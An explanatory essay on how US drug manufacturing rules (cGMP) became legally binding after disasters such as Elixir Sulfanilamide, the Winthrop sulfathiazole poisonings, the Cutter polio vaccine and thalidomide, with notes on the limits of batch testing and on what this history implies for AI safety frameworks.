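# How disasters made drug manufacturing codes binding, and what that implies for AI safety standards

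## What a process code is and why drug makers needed one

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules for how companies must make medicines. It covers factory buildings, staff, written procedures, records, laboratory tests and complaint handling. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a legally binding version called current good manufacturing practice (cGMP). Congress made compliance a legal duty in 1962, and the detailed regulations now in force date largely from 1978. Before 1962, the law only partly covered manufacturing methods, and much of what careful firms did was voluntary.

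GMP is a process code, a set of rules for how people must do a piece of work rather than a test the finished product must pass.

### Process codes and other kinds of rule

A process code sets rules for how a drug is made, such as filtering the air in the filling room, having a second person check the weighing, and recording the result. This differs from a product standard, which applies to the finished drug and might require that a vial of injectable medicine contain no microbes and have the strength printed on its label. A firm that works carelessly can still, by luck, produce a vial that meets the product standard, but it has broken the process code.

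US drug law contains both. The U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* title lists the conditions that make a drug "adulterated", a legal status that bars it from sale. One clause applies to drugs sold under a name listed in an official compendium, a reference book of drug standards and the tests for them. Such a drug is adulterated if its strength, quality or purity does not meet the book's standard and the label does not plainly state the difference. Another clause, added in 1962, makes a drug adulterated if its manufacturing methods, facilities or controls do not conform to cGMP.

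The same part of the statute treats certain high-risk medical devices as adulterated if they lack a required premarket approval. Under premarket approval, a firm may not start selling a product until the regulator agrees. That is a single decision about one product, whereas a process code applies to every batch for as long as the firm makes the drug. In practice the two overlap. FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* describes approval as the first step for prescription drugs, and the review includes an assessment of the manufacturing process and the factory.

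Under a binding process code, a firm breaks the law as soon as it skips a required step, even if nobody is hurt. A liability rule applies only after harm, when someone who has suffered a loss sues and the defendant has to pay if a court finds that it did not take reasonable care.

### From custom to binding rule

A voluntary norm is a practice that firms follow by choice, agreement or custom and can drop without legal penalty. It is unlawful to break a binding rule, and firms can be penalized for doing so whether or not anyone was hurt. Several degrees lie between a loose habit and a binding rule.

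Custom binds manufacturers the least. Early in the twentieth century Harvey Wiley, the chemist who led federal food regulation, wanted ketchup makers to give up the preservative sodium benzoate but could not simply outlaw it. *God, Motherhood and the Flag* (Junod, 2004), a short history by an FDA historian, recounts how he instead sent his chemists into the ketchup plants to show that sanitary ingredients and methods were enough to keep the product from spoiling. A manufacturer who saw this and changed nothing broke no law. An industry code goes a little further, since firms write the practice down and agree to it, usually through a trade association. A member that ignores the code may lose its membership or its reputation, but it faces no fine.

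A regulator can also publish guidance. FDA explains in *Background*, its page on guidance practices, that these documents give the agency's current thinking on matters such as manufacturing, testing and inspection, and are not legally binding. A firm still takes some risk by ignoring them, because they show how the agency interprets the regulations it enforces.

Even without a regulator, courts can turn a practice into a kind of obligation by using it to judge negligence. In a well-known American case, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges up the coast from Norfolk, Virginia, in March 1928 when an easterly gale sank the last barge of each tow off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast two forecasts a day by radio. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater after the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, but the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*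 had no working receivers, so their masters never heard it.

In *The Tj Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected the tug owner's defence that only one towing line supplied its tugs with receivers and that the radio statute of the time dealt with transmitters for calling for help. Hand reasoned that common practice is usually a fair measure of prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device, so courts must in the end decide what care requires. The tugs shared the liability with the barges, which had leaked and whose pumps had failed.

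The court thus made the tug owner pay for omitting a practice that few firms followed and no statute required. But the owner had to pay only because two barges were lost and the court found that the tugs would have taken shelter if they had had working radios. An owner whose tug reached New York safely without a receiver owed nothing. A negligence standard like this gives firms a reason to take care, but it is not a binding rule as defined above.

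Regulation with penalties closes that gap. Under the general part of the cGMP rules, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs* (1978), failing to comply with any of the regulations makes the drug adulterated and exposes the person responsible to regulatory action. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* section forbids anyone to put an adulterated drug into interstate commerce. According to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, the agency can ask a court to seize the drugs or order the firm to stop violating cGMP, even without direct evidence of a defect affecting the drug's performance. It can also bring criminal cases, seeking fines and jail time.

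An "adulterated" drug may therefore have nothing wrong with it. FDA usually advises patients not to interrupt their treatment when a manufacturer has broken cGMP, because stopping could do them more harm. FDA says it cannot force a company to recall a drug, but it can request a recall, warn the public and seize the stock.

FDA reads the word "current" as requiring manufacturers to use up-to-date technologies and systems, so equipment that was among the best ten or twenty years ago may no longer be adequate. The legal duty can therefore rise as good practice improves, without a new act of Congress each time.

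### Why testing the finished drug is not enough

A firm can test only a sample of its medicines, because testing uses up what it tests. Testing alone is therefore not enough to protect patients from poor medicines, so the factory and its paperwork need checking too, even though poor paperwork does not itself hurt patients.

Suppose a fraction *p* of the units in a large batch are contaminated, and a laboratory tests *n* units picked at random. Each tested unit has a 1 − *p* chance of being clean. The batch passes only if all *n* are clean, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The results below are for a sample of 20 units and a test that never misses a contaminated unit.

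| Contaminated units in the batch | Calculation | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9<sup>20</sup> | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99<sup>20</sup> | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999<sup>20</sup> | 98% |

The test usually catches widespread contamination but rarely catches contamination in only a few units. FDA's September 2004 guidance on sterile drugs gives the example of a batch of 10,000 units in which 1 in 1,000 is contaminated. Ten units could infect a patient, yet the batch would pass the test 98 times out of 100.

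The laboratory would need a very large sample to catch the problem reliably. If it tests a fraction *f* of that batch, each of the ten bad units goes untested with a probability of about 1 − *f*, and all ten go untested with a probability of about (1 − *f*)<sup>10</sup>. Reducing this to 5 percent requires an *f* of about 0.26, so the firm would have to destroy about a quarter of every batch and would still miss the problem one time in twenty. FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets out of 2 million. If 2,000 of the 2 million were bad, the sample would contain none of them about nine times in ten.

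Even these figures overstate the test's ability to detect contamination. The formula assumes that the laboratory picks units at random from the whole batch. But contamination often follows an event, such as a worker reaching into the filling line to fix a stoppage, and a sample taken from only one part of the run can miss the affected units. FDA therefore recommends taking samples from the beginning, middle and end of a run, and from around any such intervention. Something in the sample may also stop microbes from growing in the laboratory, so that a contaminated unit looks clean. According to the European Pharmacopoeia, as quoted in BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022), a satisfactory result means only that no contaminating microbe was found in the sample examined, under the conditions of the test.

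The alternative is to control the causes of contamination. A torn filter or a badly set steriliser can affect thousands of vials at once, and an engineer can find the tear far more easily than a laboratory can find one bad vial in a thousand. A draft of *Process Validation*, FDA's Guidance for Industry on proving that a process works (finalised in 2011), states the general principle that firms design or build quality into a drug and cannot adequately assure it merely by inspection and testing.

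FDA staff once argued over this. Junod quotes the recollection of an official, Al Barnard, whose colleague wanted the agency to certify all drugs, as it then did antibiotics. Barnard replied that certification did no more to ensure a perfect drug supply than any other system. He thought the agency needed inspectors who stayed in a plant long enough to learn whether its process "could be consistently repeated". His account is one man's memory of an office conversation and includes no data. The sampling arithmetic supports him when defects are rare, but a test catches most of them when they are common, which is one reason cGMP still requires laboratory tests on each batch before release.

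### What a GMP code contains

The detailed US rules for finished medicines are in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the government's online text of its regulations, under the title *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978). They run from plumbing to the storage of labels. The parts that matter most for a comparison with other industries are these:

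- **Written procedures.** The firm writes down how to do each job, follows the text, and records and justifies any departure from it. *Example: a cleaning procedure for a tablet press names who cleans it, how, and how often.*
- **Batch records.** Each batch has its own file, with the dates, equipment, ingredients, weights, test results and the people who did or checked each significant step. *Example: one worker adds an ingredient, a second verifies it, and the file identifies both.*
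- **An independent quality unit.** A designated person or group inside the firm has the authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished drugs. *Example: the production manager wants to ship a batch today, and the quality unit refuses because a page of the record is missing.*
- **Validation.** The firm gathers evidence that a process reliably does what it is supposed to do. *Example: staff place hardy bacterial spores in the hardest-to-reach corners of a sealed filling chamber, run the decontamination cycle, and count the survivors.*
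- **Investigation of deviations.** Any unexplained discrepancy or failed specification leads to a thorough written inquiry, even if the batch has already left the factory. *Example: a batch yields far fewer tablets than its ingredients should have made, so the firm finds out why and checks other batches that may share the fault.*
- **Complaints and recall.** The firm keeps a file of complaints, reviews them for signs of a faulty product, and can trace where each lot went. *Example: a pharmacist reports a cloudy vial, and the lot number leads to every customer who received vials from that lot.*

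The parts depend on one another. The cloudy vial is little use as evidence unless its lot number leads to a batch record that shows which steriliser the vial went through, on what date, and which other batches went through it that week. Someone then needs the authority to stop those batches. The quality unit formally has that authority, but its members work for the company whose product they may have to reject, which is why outside inspection matters. The regulations require firms to keep their production and control records ready for inspectors.

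Most GMP rules let the firm decide how to do the work. It must have a cleaning procedure and follow it, for example, but it chooses the procedure. Other rules are exact because the danger is specific and well understood. A firm must make penicillin in separate facilities from other human medicines, and may not use filters that contain asbestos. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend the flexible type, which they call management-based regulation, for artificial intelligence. According to the summary in the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), they argue that AI is too varied for a prescriptive approach to work well.

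### The question for AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published a safety framework, a written policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches set thresholds. A safety framework is a process code in the sense used here because it governs how the company works and does not certify that a given model is safe.

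Drug makers, too, once followed best practices largely by choice. Junod writes that historical circumstances have always determined the form and extent of manufacturing controls. Some of those circumstances were lethal, including a contaminated batch of the drug sulfathiazole in 1940. Did disasters make the drug code binding, or did they only speed up or reshape a change already under way? And must binding rules for AI wait for an AI disaster?

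## How early drug disasters produced the first manufacturing controls, 1901 to 1961

Federal control over how firms make medicines began with biologics, products such as serums and vaccines that come from living things. It was extended to ordinary drugs in 1938 through one vague word in a statute, which FDA began to define only after another poisoning. Each step followed a disaster, though the new control did not always address what had gone wrong.

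### A sick horse and the first licences

In the 1890s doctors gained an effective treatment for diphtheria, which killed large numbers of children. Producers immunized horses against the disease, and doctors injected patients with antitoxin serum from the horses' blood. One horse could supply many patients, so an infection in one horse could reach all of them.

The Board of Health in St. Louis made its own antitoxin. FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* describes antitoxin production at the time as local, with no central or uniform controls. One of the city's horses, Jim, had produced more than 30 quarts of antitoxin when he caught tetanus. His handlers killed him but did not destroy all of his serum. According to Junod (2002), in *Biologics Centennial*, investigators traced a five-year-old girl's death from tetanus in 1901 to Jim and found that two officials had allowed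 some of the contaminated serum to be distributed. Twelve more children died. Soon afterwards, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after receiving contaminated smallpox vaccine.

Those 22 deaths probably understate the national toll. At a medical meeting that December, recorded in *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902), Dr. W. R. Inge Dalton also mentioned deaths in Cleveland, Atlantic City and elsewhere. He feared the loss of trust more than the deaths, because diphtheria would kill far more children if their parents refused antitoxin. He wanted doctors to demand a guarantee of purity.

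Doctors had already had a warning in February 1901, when *Tetanus in Diphtheria Antitoxin* (1901) described about twenty deaths in Italy after injections of serum from an institute in Milan. Most of the fatal doses came from vials that the institute had filled from a single large flask on one day. The article assured English readers that their own producers took the greatest care.

Smallpox vaccine came from "vaccine farms", small businesses that usually had a stable and a room for collecting material from infected calves. State officials inspected the farms only occasionally, and users' testimonials were the main evidence of quality (Esparza, Lederman and colleagues, *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States*, 2020).

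Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act, which the medical society of the District of Columbia had proposed. Theodore Roosevelt signed it on July 1, 1902, with almost no publicity. The Act gave the government statutory authority to issue and enforce detailed rules. A board of three surgeons general, from the Army, the Navy and the Marine Hospital Service, wrote the regulations, and the Secretary of the Treasury issued the licences. Esparza and colleagues report that 13 producers, including two foreign organizations, held licences by 1903. Inspections and laboratory controls backed the licences, and some firms later lost theirs because they failed to meet the requirements. The licence was therefore binding, because a producer could lose its right to sell even if it had not hurt anyone.

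However, the Act applied to products that crossed state borders. Read strictly, it would not have covered the worst of the 1901 failures, because the St. Louis board had made its serum for the city's own patients. The Act also did not regulate pills, syrups and other ordinary drugs.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the word "adequate"

Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, came as tablets and powder until 1937, when a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the firm sent out 633 shipments. Nobody had tested whether the mixture was toxic,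 although medical journals had already published evidence that diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys.

The elixir killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) counts 105 deaths and more than 300 people hospitalized. Massengill first sent telegrams asking salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without warning them that it could kill. FDA insisted on a second, stronger message and assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed, and those six gallons had caused all the harm.

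The 1906 food and drug statute did not forbid the sale of a toxic medicine. FDA could seize the elixir only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. Ballentine notes that FDA would have had no charge to bring if Massengill had called it a "solution".

The firm's owner, Samuel Evans Massengill, denied responsibility and insisted that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product". He was right in the narrow sense that the workers had made exactly what the chemist specified. Even the most careful batch records would have shown only that the poisonous product was made consistently. But the firm had not tested the formula for safety. The main remedy in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Franklin Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938, was to require such evidence. According to FDA, a manufacturer had to show the agency that a new drug was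 safe before selling it.

The same Act also required that the methods, facilities and controls used to make a new drug be "adequate". This was the first federal manufacturing requirement for ordinary drugs, although better manufacturing would not have prevented the disaster that preceded it. According to AIHP, warnings in medical journals about sulfanilamide had led FDA to survey the drug's manufacturers in the summer of 1937, before the deaths, and to draft an outline for regulating it. The elixir reached patients before FDA could put the plan into effect.

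Congress left "adequate" for FDA and the firms to interpret. Like "current" in the later cGMP law, the word let the regulator require more over time. But until the regulator explains what it requires, a firm can decide for itself what the word means. Junod writes that FDA added its first set of questions to guide manufacturers on the adequacy of their controls only after the Winthrop poisonings of 1940 and 1941. The questions became part of the new drug application, the file a firm submits before it may sell a new drug.

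### Winthrop's sulfathiazole tablets

Doctors used sulfathiazole, a relative of sulfanilamide, against pneumonia and staphylococcus infections of the blood. It came on the market in 1940, so the 1938 Act applied to it. Time magazine called its maker, the Winthrop Chemical Company, "a reputable Manhattan firm".

In December 1940 Winthrop shipped about 410,000 sulfathiazole tablets from a batch marked MP029. Several days later a doctor complained that the tablets had made a patient dangerously drowsy. The company's chemists found phenobarbital, a sedative that can kill in large doses.

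The mistake happened while the firm was making the tablets, according to a reference book on disasters quoted in *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*. According to a handbook on drug contamination quoted in the same paper, the tablets in one lot contained no sulfathiazole and an average of 350 milligrams of phenobarbital, when 100 to 150 milligrams is enough to put a person to sleep. Two tablets would have delivered roughly five to seven sleeping doses. A patient with pneumonia would also have gone without the medicine meant to treat it.

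If that figure is right, the contamination was so widespread that a chemical test of almost any tablet in the lot would have revealed it. Winthrop needed a procedure that kept the two powders apart, and a check of the tablets' identity that someone had to complete before the batch left the plant. GMP codes now require both. These steps are inexpensive, but a busy firm can skip them many times before anything goes wrong.

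The slow recall made the harm worse. Winthrop's chemists found the phenobarbital after a complaint that came within days of the December shipment, but no national warning went out until the end of March 1941. Morris Fishbein, editor of the American Medical Association's journal, then told doctors and druggists to look for the lot number. He traced the first information about the contamination to Farmington, Missouri. Hundreds of federal inspectors searched for the tablets. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, publicly complained that Winthrop had not notified the agency immediately and had not satisfactorily explained why.

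By April 2 the American Medical Association reported that searchers had recovered 280,000 of about 386,000 tablets. More than a quarter were still missing, some three months after Winthrop had learned of the problem. Searchers had eventually recovered about 98 percent of Massengill's elixir, by volume. The two recovery rates are not strictly comparable because the Winthrop search was still going on, but patients had already had far more time than they needed to finish a bottle of tablets.

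Nobody knows how many people the tablets killed. On March 31, Campbell cited five deaths, based on incomplete reports, and cautioned that the drug might not have been the only cause. A week later the medical association's journal reported 17 deaths that "may have been attributable" to the tablets. Later figures are much higher. The reference book on disasters gives at least 82 deaths, and an FDA history gives nearly 300 "deaths and injuries" combined. The contamination handbook gives 300 deaths, but *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning* rejects that number as a probable misreading of the combined figure. The toll is uncertain partly because when a patient with severe pneumonia lost consciousness and died, the pneumonia was an obvious explanation and the doctor had little reason to suspect the tablets.

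Winthrop pleaded guilty to criminal charges of adulteration and misbranding and paid a fine of $15,800, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole*. That is just under four cents for each tablet shipped. The clause that makes a drug adulterated when its maker breaches cGMP did not yet exist, and running a plant without proper controls was not a separate offence, so the government had to base its case on the tablets.

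FDA's more lasting response was to change the new drug application. After the poisonings, according to Junod, who draws on research by her fellow FDA historian John Swann, the agency added questions about manufacturing controls. These gave the word "adequate" some practical meaning. A firm that wanted to sell a new drug had to describe how it would make the drug and control its quality, and FDA could judge the answers before sales began. After approval, inspectors could compare the firm's description with the factory and see whether the plant was doing the checks described.

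The questions were guidance, and Congress had not voted on them. But a firm could not ignore them as it could a trade association's advice, because FDA controlled entry to the market for new drugs. FDA also did not need to wait for a new law, since it could use the application form to explain the word "adequate" in existing law. The Winthrop case gave it a reason to do so.

Time's *Medicine* later reported Winthrop "in trouble again", this time over 73,000 ampoules of dextrose solution and about 22,000 packages of poorly distilled water. The government alleged that they contained mould, undissolved particles and substances that cause fever. A Boston hospital had used some of the dextrose in spinal anaesthesia, and patients had shown unusual symptoms. One died, although the doctors thought he would have died anyway. Fixing the tablet room would not have been enough to prevent this, because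 the earlier problem was tablets containing the wrong drug and the new one concerned the purity of injectable solutions.

### The Cutter polio vaccine

Biologics makers had worked under federal licences for half a century by the time of the next disaster. Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California, held licence number 8 by 1912, according to Esparza and colleagues' list of licensed smallpox vaccine makers.

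Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had inactivated with formaldehyde. They had to treat the virus enough to inactivate all of it, but not so much that the vaccine became useless. The process was supposed to provide a wide margin of safety by itself, and tests of the vaccine were meant to catch accidents and any surviving virus.

There were signs before the disaster that this margin was thinner than Salk's method was supposed to provide. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) records that in March 1954, as manufacturers prepared vaccine for a large field trial, two of the first six lots failed the government's safety tests and another two failed the manufacturers' own. The organizers postponed the trial by four weeks, and ten later batches all passed.

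The trial's sponsor, a private charity called the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, had agreed in February 1954, before those failures, to use no vaccine until the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories had each tested it for safety. All five manufacturers made vaccine for the trial, but the Foundation used only vaccine from the two largest, to reduce variation. No federal regulation required these precautions.

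Commercial release was less strict. On April 12, 1955, the day the successful trial results came out, the government issued its official minimum requirements and licensed six manufacturers. It released most lots after reviewing the manufacturers' records. Its own laboratory completed cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half of the lots, and monkey tests on six. The Public Health Service later admitted that the records had a serious weakness, because manufacturers had to report only on the lots they wanted to sell. A firm that discarded one lot in three because the virus had survived could therefore look as reliable on paper as a firm that had never had a failure.

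The first reports of paralysis in vaccinated children arrived on April 25 and 26. On April 27 the Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine, and the company notified all its distributors in less than an hour. By then hundreds of thousands of children had received it. In early figures, the rate of polio among the roughly 409,000 recipients of Cutter's vaccine was 17 per 100,000 in a month, against less than 1 per 100,000 among the nearly five million people who received other firms' vaccine.

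The total depends on when the count ended and whom it included, because vaccinated children also infected people around them.

| Source | Vaccinated people | Family contacts | Community contacts | Total cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Langmuir and colleagues, to October 1955 | 79 | 105 | 20 | 204 |
| Later review by the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) | 94 | 126 | 40 | 260 |

The lower count comes from *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, by Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, who ran the government's tracking unit. That count includes 158 cases of paralysis and 11 deaths. The CDC's figures appear in *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*. Accounts that give far fewer deaths, such as five, seem to count only people who received the injection.

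The results for individual lots are more informative about the process than the totals, because they show that the same company, using nominally the same process, produced vaccine that ranged from apparently harmless to very dangerous. Langmuir and colleagues linked 67 cases to two lots that school clinics had given to 44,000 children, a rate of about 152 per 100,000. Another lot went to 34,000 children with no associated cases. Most of the other clinic lots had rates between 12 and 15 per 100,000.

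The government's investigators could not establish exactly why virus had survived in the dangerous lots that passed. As Time reported that summer, they blamed inadequate inactivation and "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's own safety tests, which had used only small samples. The Surgeon General said he had no evidence that Cutter had deliberately taken shortcuts. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, likewise names several causes, including an inactivation procedure that the manufacturers did not completely understand. A court later held Cutter liable for compensation without finding it negligent, according to a web essay of the same title.

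So Cutter is a poor example of a firm that caused a disaster by ignoring the rules. The government issued the first minimum requirements in 1954 as a guide without legal force, but the Public Health Service wrote that manufacturers had fully accepted and applied such guides. The contaminated lots could still have passed if the same requirements had been binding, so their content had to change as well as their legal status.

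Within a month of the recall, the government had revised its requirements to include uniform sampling and more tests at two critical points in production. One of these tests used samples from the filled containers to catch contamination late in the process. The Public Health Service also decided to make the minimum requirements mandatory by writing them into official regulations. It created a separate division for biologics, and by July it had assigned six scientists to the six manufacturers' plants. It argued that the safety of any product that has to meet very precise standards, whether a vaccine or a jet engine, depends mainly on tests during production, and that a final test cannot replace them.

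The government made these changes under the 1902 Act, which Congress had never fundamentally altered. The Public Health Service promised to review whether it needed new powers, but it made the changes without waiting for them.

Caution also left many children unprotected. On May 7 the Surgeon General recommended suspending vaccinations, and supplies recovered slowly. By late summer only 6.5 million of a planned 20 million children had received the vaccine, and polio was still spreading. Langmuir and colleagues published preliminary figures for children aged six to ten in New York State outside New York City, which show about 4 paralytic cases per 100,000 among the vaccinated and 21 among the unvaccinated. The groups were not randomly chosen, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the delay led to some paralytic cases that vaccination would have prevented.

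### What stayed voluntary in the 1950s

After 1955 the government assigned a scientist to each polio vaccine manufacturer's plant, but a company that made old-fashioned headache tablets might have no federal approval of its methods.

After the Winthrop case, FDA questioned manufacturers about their controls through the new drug application. *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's official history, counts more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years after the 1938 Act and 13,000 by 1962. But medicines already on sale before the Act generally needed no application, so their makers had no file in which to commit to manufacturing controls. A firm could therefore run one production line under controls that FDA had reviewed and another under whatever controls it chose.

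Even for new drugs, the value of a firm's promises depended on inspection. Junod writes that by the 1950s FDA relied on inspectors to check whether firms actually used the controls in their approved applications. Those inspectors could be tough. Arthur Beebe, who worked for the agency for forty years, recalled that an inspector who returned from a two-week trip without a seizure or two drew some suspicion. Beebe himself developed three prosecutions during a short posting to Boston. He recalled that FDA only later moved towards giving firms a chance to correct their faults first.

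"Voluntary" is therefore a slightly misleading description of the decade. FDA did punish companies, but the cases Beebe described concerned adulterated and misbranded products. Companies decided for themselves much of how they made drugs outside the application process. Paul Hile, a senior FDA official, recalled that in the years before its intensive inspections of the 1960s, the agency expected firms to find out for themselves what the law required and then do it.

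Inspectors also had limited access to production and control records until the 1962 amendments expanded FDA's powers to see them. Without those records, an inspector could walk through a clean room and sample a finished tablet, but might have no way to learn that nobody had checked the weighing or that the previous three batches had failed. The polio investigators had recently run into the same problem with vaccine lots that never appeared in the government's files.

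From the 1940s to the 1960s, FDA spent more regulatory effort on the abuse of amphetamines and barbiturates than on all its other drug problems combined. Some inspectors went undercover as truck drivers to catch illegal sellers, which left fewer to inspect factories.

Beebe thought that the large companies, given this freedom, had only occasional trouble with labelling, potency, sterility and cross-contamination (the mixing of one drug into another). This is one experienced man's recollection, and it covers only problems that inspectors of the time could notice. Gerald Vince, who later coordinated FDA's intensive inspections, recalled that when binding rules were introduced in the 1960s, he found marginal firms that lacked basic controls and "chose to continue doing business as they had for the twenty years" before.

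## How good manufacturing practice became legally binding

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which added the clause that makes a drug legally adulterated if its maker breaches current good manufacturing practice (cGMP). FDA, the companies and the courts then spent about twenty years working out what the clause required and whether FDA's detailed rules were advice or law.

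### A price investigation and a dangerous sedative

The amendments began as an inquiry into prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, which had been investigating how large companies set prices, starting with steel. In 1959 he opened hearings on prescription drugs. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. His most controversial proposal was to change drug patent law so that more companies could compete.

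Public alarm over thalidomide then pushed Congress to act. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced the drug in 1956 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at FDA, refused to approve it because the company had too little clinical evidence, especially on the effects of long-term use. By autumn 1961 health officials abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs.

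Merrell had meanwhile distributed the drug to American doctors as an experimental product, without FDA's knowledge. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* says that the drug reached nearly 20,000 patients and that the agency identified 17 American cases of birth defects.

Thalidomide tablets made exactly to specification still harmed fetuses, so rules about clean rooms or batch records would not have helped. The safety review that Congress created in 1938 had kept the drug off the American market, but thalidomide exposed weak control over experimental drugs. Congress fixed that weakness in 1962 with a law that also contained an unrelated manufacturing rule.

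### How the manufacturing clause got into the bill

The manufacturing rule came from officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, FDA's parent department. The National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) is an interview with the lawyer who drafted most of the department's food and drug bills. On July 1, 1960, Secretary Arthur Flemming sent the Speaker of the House a bill Ellenbogen had drafted. Under the bill, a drug would count as adulterated if its maker had not prepared or packed it under adequate manufacturing controls. The bill also provided for wider inspection powers, reports of side effects, and government testing of every batch of antibiotics. Merrell applied to sell thalidomide more than two months later.

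Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed Ellenbogen, thought that Kefauver's hearings had pushed the department to produce the draft. Ellenbogen insisted that officials had been considering such changes long before and that the timing was a coincidence. The hearings probably set the timing, while much of the content came from people who had spent years working with the 1938 Act. Flemming had explained the need for the amendments to Kefauver's subcommittee in early June 1960, and one of Ellenbogen's own memos described the draft as having gone to Congress on a "crash" basis. But Ellenbogen thought he had already drafted some of the provisions repeatedly.

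Those people knew where the Act was weak. *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973) reproduces a list of ten defects that FDA Commissioner George Larrick later gave to a House subcommittee. Two of them were that the law did not assure the quality of "old" drugs as it did that of new ones, and that FDA's power to inspect factories was too narrow.

Kefauver's relations with the department were poor. Ellenbogen recalled some resentment that the senator had taken the department's proposals and promoted them himself, and he believed that Kefauver then lobbied hard to keep the administration from submitting a rival bill. Kefauver also had trouble with his Senate colleagues. James Eastland, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, left him out of a first round of negotiations over the bill. When Kefauver found out, he denounced the committee on the Senate floor.

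On July 19, 1962, Eastland's committee sent the full Senate a bill that already contained the phrase "current good manufacturing practice". On August 3 President Kennedy proposed changes, and the committee reopened the bill as the controversy over thalidomide grew. The main argument over the manufacturing clause had shifted from whether to include one to how much legal force FDA's regulations under it should have. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, the explanation the agency published with its 1978 rules, traces the changes.

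| Version of the clause, 1962 | Status of FDA's manufacturing regulations |
|---|---|
| Senate committee, July 19 | Interpretations that a court would accept as evidence of good practice unless the firm rebutted them |
| Kennedy's proposal, August 3 | Regulations that define good practice, issued only after an opportunity for a formal hearing |
| Senate committee, August 21 | No special provision, so FDA would use its general power to issue regulations |
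| House committee, September 22 | Regulations that define good practice, again with formal hearings |
| Final law, October 10 | The same as the Senate's August version |

Kennedy's advisers worried that under the July text every enforcement case would turn into a new trial about what good practice was. The Senate committee agreed and removed the provision that worried them, but it saw no need for formal hearings either. Under the July text, a drug was adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it did not conform to good practice. The committee widened this clause in August to include drugs made by a firm that did not operate or administer those methods, facilities or controls in conformity with good practice, so a company with a well-designed factory would still break the law by running it badly. Kefauver told the Senate that the committee had strengthened the provision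 considerably since July.

Representative Paul Schenck of Ohio argued for the Senate's approach because it was more flexible. He said the clause would let the government require all companies to observe the high standards "now followed by the better manufacturers". He added that its main purpose was to hold old drugs to the standards that already applied to new ones. Oren Harris, who chaired the House committee and co-sponsored the law, accepted the change.

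Section 101 of the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) requires manufacturers to follow good practice to assure that a drug is safe and has the identity, strength, quality and purity that its maker claims for it. The law also made manufacturers register every year, required FDA to inspect each plant at least once every two years, and gave inspectors better access to records. The final text left out the price controls in Kefauver's original bill.

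McFadyen thought that Congress would probably have passed no law without thalidomide. That is one historian's judgement, but the history of the 1938 Act supports it, since that bill had sat in Congress for years before the elixir deaths. The thalidomide scandal seems to have helped the manufacturing clause become law as part of a larger package, and to have given the Senate committee a reason to reopen the text and strengthen it. The idea for the clause did not come from the scandal, because the department already had a draft, which dealt with a different problem from the one thalidomide exposed.

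### The first regulations

The FDA issued its first manufacturing regulations under the new law in 1963. Manufacturers had some influence over them, as they had over earlier controls. Junod writes that industry and government have generally adopted manufacturing regulations as "a necessary evil", and that such rules have always been more of a negotiated process than a finished product. Companies want to reach the market quickly, while regulators want to stop shortcuts that harm patients or give a company an unfair advantage.

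The early rules included some specific duties. By the 1970s, for example, they required a second person to check work that depended on human judgement, such as laboratory calculations. But the FDA later acknowledged that many of the requirements had prompted questions about "interpretation, vagueness, and omissions".

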